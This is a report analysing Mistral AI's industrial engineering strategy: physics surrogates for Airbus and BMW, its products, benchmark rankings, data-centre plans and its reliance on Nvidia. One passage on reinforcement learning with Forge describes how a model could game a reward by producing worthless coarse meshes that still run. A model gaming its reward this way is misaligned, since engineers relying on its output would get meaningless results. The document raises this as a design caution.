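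Published work on crash networks does not yet fully address uncertainty or failure detection, which Elrefaie and colleagues leave to future research. *CarBench* reports margins, but only for each model's average score over all the test cars, so an engineer can't use them to judge how far to trust the prediction for one car.

### Early design and safety decisions

The argument for using surrogates early in design is strong because a network that is right most of the time lets engineers drop the worst ideas quickly, and a mistake at this stage does little harm.

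But searching many designs tends to make the best one look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tries 5,000 mirrors that all have the same true drag, and the surrogate's errors are independent with a typical size of 4 newtons. The mirror that looks best will appear about 15 newtons better than it is, purely by chance. That is nearly twice the 8 newtons that the whole mirror adds in the earlier example. Errors for similar mirrors are partly shared, so the real effect would be smaller, but the winner of a big search will still usually have more drag than the surrogate predicts. The engineer should therefore run the solver on a group of the leading designs, including some that look slightly worse than the winner.

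The solver is also needed when the predicted difference between two designs is smaller than the surrogate's error, when several networks disagree, or when the design has a feature missing from the training data.

Today's crash surrogates are not accurate enough for deciding that a car is safe. Their published errors are as large as the changes engineers look for, and an average over the whole car can hide a large error at one weld near the driver's knees. A missed failure could also kill someone, which makes errors more serious here than in drag prediction, where a missed improvement only wastes some fuel.

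Surrogates could still make cars safer in a more limited role. A carmaker can simulate only some of the possible combinations of speed, angle and obstacle. A fast network could screen thousands more and flag those that look dangerous for the solver to check. False alarms would waste a few solver runs. The danger is that engineers would assume the unflagged crashes were safe.

### What the tests say about Airbus and BMW

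Very little of this evidence bears directly on Mistral's work for Airbus and BMW. The wing results are the closest to Airbus's business, but they cover only simple aircraft in cruising flight, and the example Airbus gives is designing parts. Predicting the stress in a bracket is a different problem from predicting the airflow over a wing. If Airbus wants help with aerodynamics, it will also need predictions that account for engines, flaps and landing gear.

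For BMW, the gap is larger. The car body in the Nvidia and General Motors study has 380,000 elements, a small fraction of the number in today's industrial crash models. BMW also simulates side impacts, offset crashes and collisions with pedestrians, but both May studies cover only head-on impacts. BMW's archive could well support a more accurate network than any of those tested. None of the tests covers Crash Intelligence, and Mistral's published errors for Crashtral don't come from BMW's cars.

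On 21 October 2026, Mistral and Nvidia promised benchmarks and open datasets for comparing the accuracy and performance of physics models. They also plan tests of whether AI agents can use engineering software, complete jobs with many steps and get technically correct results, and of how much time and computing the agents need. The tests are to cover computer-aided engineering and chip design. The announcement gave no release date.

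Neil Ashton, who speaks for the project at Mistral, is well placed to build such tests because he led the work on DrivAerML, the detailed car dataset on which Emmi developed AB-UPT. But Mistral and Nvidia both make models that the benchmarks would rank. If they publish the solver's results for the test designs, developers could train on them, even by accident, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of accuracy. A manufacturer such as BMW, which has many unreleased simulations, can avoid this by applying the same method to them.

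## Mistral's products, from models to on-site engineers

Even with an accurate surrogate, engineers still have to find the right drawing, decide what to change, set up the conditions, check the answer and record what happened. Mistral wants to sell software and the services of its specialists for all of these tasks. In November 2026, its home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, listed open-weight models, Forge for adapting them, Studio for building agents, the Vibe agent, and hosting. Mistral for Industrial Engineering adds physics AI and engineering specialists. Mensch calls the whole range "the full stack", but customers can buy a single layer.

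### What a customer can buy

Mistral's largest general model, Mistral Large 4, came out as a preview on 6 October 2026. It reads text and images and has about 1.05 trillion parameters. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the network uses only 4 of its 128 "experts" (separate blocks of parameters) for each token, plus one block that it always uses. That leaves 49 billion active parameters, about 5% of the total.

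This design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1,050 gigabytes, so a company that installs it on-premises needs at least fourteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That much hardware won't fit in a helicopter, but Mistral also has the Ministral 3 models for small computers, with 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters.

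Customers use Forge to train a model further on their own data. Mistral wrote in October that it had trained Large 4 in the same environment that Forge customers get. The environment includes reinforcement learning, so a carmaker could have a model write input files for its solver and reward it for each file that runs to the end. But the model could earn that reward by making the mesh so coarse that the result is worthless. The reward therefore also has to depend on the physics, and someone who knows the solver has to design it.

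*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Mistral's own researchers achieved this gain on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. A manufacturer with fewer examples and no clear way to score answers may gain much less.

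Studio is for building and tracking agents. It includes a registry of a company's agents, models, datasets, tools and workflows, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*. Airbus would need a record like this if an inspector asked which version of which model had drafted a document two years earlier.

Vibe is the agent that employees use directly. Mistral first used the name for its coding tool, then extended it in May to cover Le Chat's work too. Patience (2026), in *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*, describes two modes. Work Mode connects to Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and similar programs, drafts documents, analyses data and shows the user each step it takes. Code Mode writes software in isolated sessions that keep running after the programmer switches off the computer. All the connections Patience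 lists are to office or programming tools, so an engineer who wants Vibe to open a crash simulation would need someone to build that connection.

Mistral's own engineers may well connect the models to a customer's databases and adapt them. They work alongside the customer's staff, as in the nine-person teams at Airbus. Mistral has advertised for people with experience of running simulations on computer clusters, who are hard to find. Emmi's 30 or so specialists could provide three Mistral experts for each of ten teams, but that would leave none to do research. Mistral can sell another copy of its software at little cost, but each new team needs more engineers, so the supply of engineers probably limits how many industrial customers it can serve well.

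Customers can run the models on-premises, in a private part of a cloud provider's data centre, or on Mistral's own machines.

### One design change, from request to result

This example is invented because neither Airbus nor BMW has described a design that went through the whole chain. An engineer asks Vibe to find a mirror housing that cuts drag by at least 5 newtons and keeps the glass the same size.

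Vibe passes the request to Large 4, which breaks it into tasks and calls a search tool to find the current CAD file and the specification. If the company has used Forge to train the model on its documents, the model is more likely to interpret their abbreviations correctly. The company's CAD program, which is not a Mistral product, then makes 300 versions of the housing with different depths, angles and edges.

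Physics AI predicts the pressure and friction on the whole car for each version. This takes ten minutes at two seconds each, the time Emmi's researchers reported for SUVs. Ordinary software adds up the forces. Large 4 then picks ten promising shapes, prepares the input files for the conventional solver and queues them. A few days later, the results confirm that six of the ten save 5 newtons. One of those would throw rainwater onto the side window, so the engineer rejects it and chooses another. Studio keeps the model versions, inputs and results so that a colleague can retrace the decision.

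The evidence for each link in this chain varies a lot:

| Step | Component | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the model to company data | Forge | Mistral used the same environment to train Large 4 |
| Plan the work | Vibe or a Studio agent, with Large 4 | Independent tests on coding, science and office tasks |
| Find drawings and reports | Search tool | BMW has demonstrated a similar search with Crash Intelligence |
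| Change the shape | Customer's CAD program, run by the agent | Described only |
| Predict the drag | Physics AI | Published tests on cars and wings |
| Simulate the best designs | Customer's solver, started by the agent | The solver is proven; Mistral has only described the agent's part |
| Keep a record | Studio | Described only for engineering work |

The chain is weakest where an agent has to operate engineering software. Mistral and Nvidia promised tests of this in October but have not published results. The pedestrian-protection study shows that such a chain can work, but only on one narrow problem where the researchers knew in advance which dimensions could change.

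The language model would add very little to the cost. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens that Large 4 reads and $2.10 per million that it writes. If the job involves reading 500,000 tokens and writing 50,000, it costs:

0.5 × $0.70 + 0.05 × $2.10 ≈ $0.46

An agent may reread the same material many times, but even a hundred times as many tokens would cost only $46. Emmi's researchers estimated that a detailed car simulation costs $2,000, so the ten solver runs would cost about $20,000. A manufacturer should therefore care far more about whether the model chooses the right ten designs than about its price per token.

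### Quality control and robotics

For quality control, Mistral offers a general model that can examine images, and engineers who could build it into an inspection system. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that manufacturing and visual grounding were among the main uses Mistral intended for Large 4. Visual grounding means finding the part of an image that matches a description. An inspector could give the model a photograph of a car door, ask it to find scratches, and get back their positions. Mistral says Large 4 is better at visual grounding than the leading closed models.

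A factory would still need cameras, consistent lighting and a way to take bad parts off the line. It would also need a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose one part in 1,000 has a defect, and the model catches 95% of the defects but also flags 1% of the good parts. Out of 100,000 parts, it finds 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 999 good ones. More than nine in ten flagged parts are fine, but someone has to check every flagged part. A good score on a general image test is weak evidence that a model's false alarm rate would be low enough for a factory. A small network trained on photographs of that one door might do better.

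Robotics is further off. Mistral AI mentioned it when describing Mistral for Industrial Engineering in May, but named no robot, control software or factory trial. The only other links are Mistral's research with AMIAD and BMW's interest in robotics as a later use. ASML's work on control loops is closer to running a real machine, although neither ASML nor Mistral has said how far it has got.

### Why Mistral turned to industry

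Mistral began by releasing models that anyone could download, then added a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. By the summit, it was presenting itself mainly as a supplier to companies and governments. Mensch said this was because engineers outside software had been neglected and because a supplier needs to control every layer.

Critics think Mistral also had little choice. Patience wrote that Mistral was unlikely to lead the race for the best general model and was betting on a position in industry that would be easier to defend. Le Monde Informatique, adapting a column from the American magazine Computerworld, said Mistral had clearly been left behind in language models, especially since Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and would not be the company to bet on if only the biggest and most versatile model mattered. But the column argued that companies would eventually demand the same security,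 predictability and control from AI as from their other software, which would favour Mistral. The columnist became interested in the company again when Brian Hall, who had run product marketing at Google Cloud, joined as marketing chief.

The critics are probably right that Mistral's position in general models made industry more attractive, but that doesn't make the move a retreat. Leading laboratories want industrial customers too. Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models in the world, made a broad agreement with the Japanese industrial group Hitachi in the same month, as ActuIA noted. Mistral also went on to train its largest model yet. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that Europe could now build on its own foundation models and "not only the application layer".

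### How Mistral Large 4 ranks

Large 4 is well behind the best closed models and somewhat behind the best Chinese open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. The scores for Large 4 come from *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' page comparing Mistral's models, and the other models' scores come from the latest version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October.

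| Model | Developer | Open weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Yes, but released later | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 (high reasoning) | Mistral | Yes | 26 |
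| Mistral Large 4 (medium reasoning) | Mistral | Yes | 23 |

On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi, whose weights were already public, was about three months behind the best closed models that the public can use. Publishing its weights is therefore not the only reason Mistral is behind.

The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the previous version of the index and 25 on the new one. At 38, it trailed open models from four Chinese developers but was the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a machine-written summary of an ActuIA article, reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude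 Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests, and 60% of the index now uses questions or answers that developers can't see. The scores alone can't show whether the open models did well on the old tests partly because their developers had trained on similar questions, or whether the new tests cover more of what these models are bad at.

Mistral's own comparisons focus on coding, where Large 4 is stronger. When it released the weights on 29 October, Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Its evidence included a score of 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept an agent's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% in the same comparison, a difference of about half a task out of 132. Artificial Analysis had measured 28% for DeepSeek's model two days earlier, perhaps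 because it used a different version or different agent software. In blind comparisons of the models' code, professional graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 64% of the time, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time.

The preview was also expensive to run. Nolan reported that comparable open models could do a task for less than a quarter of the price, and LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the running cost its biggest flaw. Mistral has since made it more economical, and says it now uses 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3. It can still be slow, taking almost 15 minutes at medium reasoning for an average task in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with under 2 minutes for the smaller and weaker Mistral Small 4.

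### What the gap means for engineers

The gap has no direct effect on physics AI, which is a separate network. A surrogate's prediction of a mirror's drag is equally accurate whether Claude or Large 4 runs the surrogate.

Using a weaker model matters somewhat more for documents, because it makes more mistakes in a draft manual and engineers then spend more time correcting them. But the model is given the drawings and doesn't need to solve a hard scientific problem, so access to the right files may matter more than a few points on an index.

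The gap matters most for agents that carry out long engineering jobs by themselves. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability:

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step jobs without an error, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 67%. Small differences between models therefore add up over a long job, although real agents can correct some of their mistakes.

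Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests in the new index, is probably the closest to this work. Agents attempt 70 scientific research tasks on a computer, and a task counts as completed only if it passes every check. GPT-6 Astra completed 63%, while the best model whose weights were already public completed 13%. Most of the open-weight models scored under 10%. Designing a car part is a different job, but an agent that often fails to complete a scientific calculation is likely to struggle with a solver too. This is a problem for Mensch's plan, which depends on agents that can try a design, learn from the result and try again.

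Manufacturers can't always use the highest-scoring model. If Airbus wants to keep military code on its own premises, it needs a model it can install there, which rules out the leading closed models unless their developers agree to special terms. Most of the remaining alternatives to Mistral are Chinese, and Stock told Nolan that someone could alter a Chinese model to leak a company's secrets. He also said that customers in manufacturing and other regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models.

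Large 4 even has an advantage in some security work. On a test that asks a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, according to Mistral. Several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused. The ability to reproduce a flaw could help Airbus's investigators, who need to know whether it is real. But Stock's description of Large 4 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity goes too far. In Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's overall security index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek's model at 57%.

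Training on a company's own data could also narrow the gap for particular tasks. BMW's chief information officer says on Mistral's page for manufacturers that BMW is combining its engineering data with Mistral's training capabilities to build "specialised AI". BMW could test this approach by giving 50 past design problems with known answers to its specialised model and to a stronger general model with access to the same files. Neither company has published such a comparison.

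### ASML, EDF and other industrial customers

Most of Mistral's other industrial customers either use different layers from BMW and Airbus or have not said which they use. For example, EDF's five-year agreement and CMA CGM's agent platform mainly involve language models.

ASML is closer to the new engineering business because its work with Mistral includes surrogate models. But the results it has announced are about diagnosing faults, and they are hard to reconcile. The summit figure was 120 times faster, while Mistral says on its home page that ASML identifies errors in its machines' subsystems "70% faster", which is a little over three times as fast if it means 70% less time. Both figures could be right if one covers only the search for a cause and the other covers the whole job, but neither company has explained the difference.

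Mistral AI says Safran and Siemens Energy are partners for physics AI, but it gave no contract length or price. Mistral also wants to use physics AI on products already in service, where solvers are too slow to keep up with live data. This could suit Safran and Siemens Energy, because aircraft engines and gas turbines have places too hot or cramped for a sensor. A surrogate model could estimate the temperature there from readings elsewhere, so an operator could see a part overheating before it failed. Neither company has said it is working on this with Mistral.

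The French oil company TotalEnergies uses Mistral's technology to help explore underground reservoirs, according to Mistral's home page. ActuIA lists the carmaker Stellantis, the railway company SNCF, Siemens and the water and waste company Veolia among Mistral's partners or clients. Mistral tells manufacturers that a third of Europe's largest industrial companies trust it, but a company that pays for a few hundred Vibe accounts could count as much towards that figure as Airbus does.

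## Data centres and computing power

Airbus can install Mistral's models on its own computers. In August 2026, most Mistral customers mainly ran the models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, according to the company's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Mistral is also spending heavily on its own computing power. Mensch told Berthelot and Mackenzie in May that he expected capital spending of about €10 billion over the next few years.

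Physics AI needs far less computing power than language models, so it doesn't explain this spending. Emmi's researchers trained AB-UPT in about seven hours on a single chip. At two seconds per prediction, one chip can evaluate about 43,000 car shapes a day.

### Why Mistral wants its own machines

Training is the biggest single computing job. After each step, thousands of chips must combine their adjustments to the model's parameters before any of them can continue, so they need to be close together and linked by very fast connections. The business news site BeBeez reported that Mistral used to rent such clusters from Microsoft and Google. Both companies also sell AI services that compete with Mistral's.

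Manufacturers that adapt a model to their own data have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they need many chips for a few weeks and far fewer afterwards. Linklaters, a law firm that advised Mistral's lenders, wrote that the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel would be used to train customers' models as well as Mistral's own. BMW has not said where it trains its Large Industry Model.

Demand for inference also has peaks. Suppose an engineering department uses 20 chips for most of the year, but 200 in the two weeks before a design deadline. If it buys 200, it will use only about 13% of their capacity over the year. It would do better to buy 20 and rent the other 180 from Mistral, which can rent them to someone else for the remaining 50 weeks. The saving is smaller when customers' peaks coincide, and European engineers mostly work the same hours.

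Other customers don't have the fourteen or more processors needed to run Large 4, so Mistral rents them anything from chips to a finished service. Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud* promises 99.9% uptime to customers who pay for priority, which allows for almost nine hours of downtime a year.

Mistral AI gave another reason when it announced Les Ulis, saying that training and inference increasingly use the same hardware. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from huge numbers of its own attempts, and producing those attempts is inference. A company with its own inference chips could use them for this at night, when customers need them less.

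### The sites

Mistral mostly buys chips and rents space for them from companies that specialise in data centres.

| Site | Power | Main use | Cost or financing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, first cluster | About 40 MW | Training | Not disclosed | In use since February 2026 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, second cluster | 44 MW, possibly the total for both | Training and inference | $830 million loan | Due in the second quarter of 2026; no opening announced |
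| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Inference | Not disclosed | Due in the third quarter of 2026; no opening announced |
| Borlänge, Sweden | Not disclosed | AI computing | €1.2 billion | First facilities due in 2027 |
| Fouju, south-east of Paris | Up to 1.4 GW, shared with partners | AI campus | Joint venture | Planned; facing legal challenges |

It is unclear whether Les Ulis opened on time. Digital Realty (2026), which hosts the chips there, gave no date when it announced the agreement in May. On 8 September, three weeks before the quarter ended, *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) listed one facility running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. Mistral has not announced an opening since. It could have started using a rented hall without a public announcement, but it had announced the project at its first conference, so its silence makes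 a delay more likely.

The French firm Eclairion owns and runs a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for it, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). Seven banks provided the money as a limited-recourse loan, which generally means that if Mistral can't repay, the banks can claim the project's chips and income but have little claim on the rest of the company. Linklaters called it the first loan of this kind for AI chips in Europe.

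The published power figures for this site conflict. NVIDIA wrote in mid-2026 that Mistral's first 18,000 chips were already running and that Mistral was building a new 44-megawatt data centre in the town. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) puts the existing training site at 40 megawatts, so the two together would need 84 megawatts. But Data Center Dynamics had earlier reported that Eclairion's site offered at most 60. Linklaters wrote that the new chips would bring Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts, which suggests that 44 is the total. That would leave less than 1.4 kilowatts for each of the 31,800 chips, too little to power and cool them by the estimate below. Eclairion may have expanded the site, or some of the chips may be elsewhere.

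According to Datacenter Forum, EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate a site in Sweden and lease capacity there to Mistral. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) describes the project as Mistral's first infrastructure investment outside France.

Mealha quotes Mensch as saying that Mistral plans in the long term "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves", and that the computing power it owns will "grow around 100%" in five years. Taken literally, 100% growth would only double Mistral's capacity, which contradicts its much larger published targets. Mensch may have meant that Mistral would own 100% of the computing power it uses.

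### From megawatts to chips

Mistral is aiming for 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2030. A site's power has to supply the chips, the other computer equipment and the cooling, so a rough estimate is:

number of chips = power of the site ÷ power per chip, including its share of everything else

About 2 kilowatts of power per chip is a reasonable estimate. Sacra's *Fluidstack European Sovereign Compute Supplier* describes another company's planned French site with 1 gigawatt for 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts each. Mistral's first cluster, with 18,000 chips and 40 megawatts, works out at 2.2 kilowatts per chip. The second cluster's 13,800 chips would have 3.2 kilowatts each if all 44 megawatts were for them, but some of that power may be for other equipment or later expansion.

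| Power | Chips at 2 kW each | Chips at 3.2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (Les Ulis) | 5,000 | 3,100 |
| 200 MW (2027 target) | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 GW (2030 target) | 500,000 | 310,000 |

With 5,000 chips, Les Ulis could run more than 350 copies of Large 4, even if each copy took fourteen chips. Each copy can serve many users at once, so this is a lot of capacity for industrial customers who mostly use their own machines.

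Mistral's data centre plan is small by American standards. Sacra's *France's 1 GW Sovereign AI Campus* describes another company's planned 1-gigawatt campus in France as Europe's answer to a single American site, run by the AI developer xAI in Memphis. Mistral hopes to reach 1 gigawatt across all its sites only in 2030. The big American companies also have far more money. Roland Berger's *AI data center study* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will invest nearly $750 billion in 2026. Mistral's €10 billion (about $11.5 billion) is 1.5% of that and has to last several years.

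### European Compute Units

On 11 August 2026, Mistral began selling some of this future capacity. Companies make multi-year commitments, which Mistral converts into European Compute Units (ECUs). These units give buyers the right to use data centres that Mistral will build later. Buyers can spend them on any of Mistral's computing products and change the mix as their needs change.

Pooling the commitments helps Mistral borrow. Suppose it wants to build a 20-megawatt site for $1 billion, and five companies each promise to pay $40 million a year for five years. No single company would need the whole site, but together they have promised $1 billion. A bank can lend against that income much more safely than against a forecast. (The figures are invented and leave out interest and running costs.)

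The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* lists the first five buyers: ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the French state's investment arm Caisse des Dépôts, and CMA CGM. ASML and CMA CGM were already investors in Mistral. Airbus and BMW were not in the group.

Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, has said that buyers commit for around five years and can't leave early. They therefore risk needing less computing than they expected, or overpaying if prices fall. If a company had agreed to pay $3 an hour for each of 1,000 chips and the market price dropped to $1.50, it would pay about $13 million a year above the market price, unless its contract allowed for this. Buyers also bear at least some of the risk that Mistral builds late. Mistral has not published prices, capacities,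 delivery dates or any compensation for delays, so outsiders can't tell how good a deal this is.

Mistral bears the risk on whatever it builds beyond those commitments. If only three of the five companies in the example signed and Mistral built the site anyway, it would have to find $400 million of other business at market prices. It also has to find new customers after five years, when its chips will be old. With limited-recourse loans, the banks would share the losses.

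A deal with Microsoft may reduce this risk considerably. On 21 July, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, according to Dastin in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft, which used to rent computing capacity to Mistral, will now rent part of the new capacity for its own cloud customers. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) mention "thousands" of new Nvidia chips. But BTW Media notes that the companies did not disclose the power capacity, locations or opening dates, or who pays if the chips go unused.

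### Can Mistral reach 1 gigawatt by 2030?

Mistral has built quickly so far. It approved its computing project in April 2025, received the first chips in July, and was using them for customers' work by February 2026. This was slightly late, as Fluidstack, a cloud company that was then Mistral's partner, had promised the cluster for 2025. But ten months is fast for about 40 megawatts, partly because Eclairion already had a site with power.

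The announced sites don't yet provide enough capacity to meet the 2027 target. The Next Web reported that Mensch put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. At that price, the €1.2 billion for Sweden pays for about 28 megawatts. Les Ulis and either 44 or 84 megawatts at Bruyères-le-Châtel bring the total to about 82 or 122 megawatts. Mistral needs roughly another 80 to 120 megawatts by the end of 2027, some of which may come from the Microsoft agreement. It could get this capacity in time if it has already reserved space in buildings with a grid connection, but otherwise it is probably too late.

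The 2030 target is much harder. Mistral would have to add about 22 megawatts a month to go from 200 megawatts at the end of 2027 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, or another 44-megawatt cluster every two months. It added about 4 megawatts a month during its first project.

Mistral could add capacity in much larger steps at Fouju, where it is planning a campus with Nvidia, Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. The campus might start operating in 2028. However, environmental groups have filed six legal challenges against it, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026). Mistral has not said how much of the campus it would use, or whether its partners' share would count towards the target.

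A 1.4-gigawatt site needs about as much electricity as one of France's larger nuclear reactors produces, so it requires high-voltage lines and substations that take years to plan and build. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) argues that France's plentiful nuclear power will help AI only if data centres get priority access to the grid and the price of connecting them is controlled. Mistral's French sites are all in the Paris region, which already has 64% of the country's data-centre power. The region's planning agency expects its data-centre power to grow almost sixfold by 2035, Le Fil IA reported, so Mistral will have many competitors for grid connections. Building in Sweden avoids some of this competition.

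Large projects can still get built in France. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, plans to open a data centre near Lille at the end of 2026, with a total investment of €8 billion (Mestayer, 2026, *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*). This is almost as much as Mistral plans to spend on all of its own data centres.

Money may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the grid. At Mensch's price, €10 billion pays for about 230 megawatts, close to the 2027 target but less than a quarter of the 2030 one. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) mentions a €4 billion investment plan, which would pay for about 90 megawatts, roughly the size of the sites announced so far. Renting buildings lowers the initial cost, but Mistral still needs chips. It borrowed about $60,000 per chip at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and 500,000 chips at that price would cost $30 billion.

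Mistral would need Microsoft, ECU buyers and banks to cover most of the difference. That could happen if demand for computing in Europe keeps growing, but the size of the five-year commitments signed so far is unknown. Several hundred megawatts by 2030 seems more likely than a full gigawatt, and Mistral itself said "up to 1 GW" in August. A shortfall would matter little to Airbus, which can run the models on its own machines or at Scaleway. It would matter more to the ECU buyers, and to Mistral's hopes of training models that can compete with the best American ones.

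## Dependence on Nvidia and a possible Mistral chip

All the chips that Mistral has announced for its data centres come from Nvidia. On 28 May, the day of the summit, CNBC reported that Mensch was interested in having Mistral design its own. In the longer interview, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), which CNBC published on 2 June, Arjun Kharpal asked how much work Mistral was doing on chip design. Mensch answered, "we don't do it yet", and said he was not ruling it out.

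He thought better chips could significantly lower the cost of producing tokens. "Owning the chips may come, I think it should come at some point," he said. For now, Mistral was relying on Nvidia, which he called a great partner, and "testing a few things here and there".

Some press coverage overstated his remarks. NDTV's headline, *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA, Plans To Design Its Own Computer Chips*, describes a plan, but the article says only that Mistral will explore the possibility. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, reported more accurately that Mistral was considering it. Neither report mentions a budget, team, date or manufacturer.

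The tests involve other companies' chips. Mensch said that Mistral was working with a few chip designers who try to make its models run on their hardware, and that they do this much better than Mistral could. He did not name them. Mistral also wants its inference software to work on many kinds of chip, so it could start using an alternative to Nvidia without designing its own chip.

### Nvidia's roles at Mistral

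Nvidia supplies the chips for both of Mistral's clusters at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and the second will use its GB300 processors. Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to train Large 4. It borrowed about $60,000 per chip for the second cluster. At that rate, the hardware used to train Large 4 would be worth about $230 million, though Mistral can reuse it for other models.

Nvidia also owns shares in Mistral and is a partner in the planned campus at Fouju. As a shareholder, it gains if Mistral's costs fall, but as a supplier, it gains if Mistral buys more chips at high prices. Its interest as a supplier is probably much stronger, since the loan for the second cluster's chips alone came to more than 40% of what all investors put into the 2025 funding round.

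The two companies also do research together. They developed the language model Mistral NeMo, and Mistral has joined the Nemotron Coalition, Nvidia's project to build a large open-weight model that companies can adapt to their own industry or language.

The engineering collaboration of October 2026 extends the relationship to physics AI. Besides the promised benchmarks, Mistral will use Nvidia's CUDA-X and Warp to speed up its physics modelling and the production of training data. CUDA-X is a collection of ready-made programs for Nvidia's processors, and Warp is a toolkit for writing simulations in the programming language Python. Mistral's models will also work with Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building 3D scenes and objects that engineers can use in simulations.

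Some parts of physics AI depend on Nvidia more than others. A trained surrogate such as AB-UPT mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, which any AI chip can do, so moving it to another supplier's hardware should be manageable. Simulation code written for Nvidia's chips is harder to move. If Mistral builds its data production around Nvidia's Warp, it would have to rewrite and retest much of that work before switching to other chips.

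### How a custom chip lowers the cost

To produce a token, a language model's chips have to read every active parameter from memory and do about two calculations with each. Large 4's 49 billion active parameters take up 24.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of the speeds involved. It can read 15.4 terabytes a second, and its latest version can do up to 13.4 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. For one token, that means:

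reading: 24.5 GB ÷ 15,400 GB/s ≈ 1.6 milliseconds

calculating: 98 billion ÷ 13.4 quadrillion per second ≈ 0.007 milliseconds

Reading takes more than 200 times as long as calculating. Large 4 would need several such chips, but they would share both the reading and the calculating. The gap narrows when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read a parameter once and use it for several of them. The balance also shifts toward calculating when the model takes in a long prompt, because it can process many tokens together. The designer of an inference-only chip can choose the amount of memory, its speed and the number of calculating circuits to suit this mix of work.

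A general-purpose chip can't match every model as well as a custom chip can. It might have slightly more or less memory than a model needs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Nvidia also sells its processors for training and scientific computing, so a customer that only runs language models pays for circuits it rarely uses.

The best evidence for the saving comes from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI compared its Jalapeño chip with Nvidia's GB300, the processor Mistral chose for its second cluster. On Kimi K2.5, a model about the size of Large 4, Jalapeño did roughly 1.5 times as much work per watt. That would cut the electricity used per token by about a third.

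OpenAI supplied the figures, although Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests used fairly short prompts and answers, which are easier to handle than the long jobs of an engineering agent. By August, Nvidia had also begun shipping Rubin, the successor to the GB300. Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar, but only Rubin was using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. This can make tokens three to five times cheaper, so Jalapeño may produce more tokens per dollar than Rubin once OpenAI adds it.

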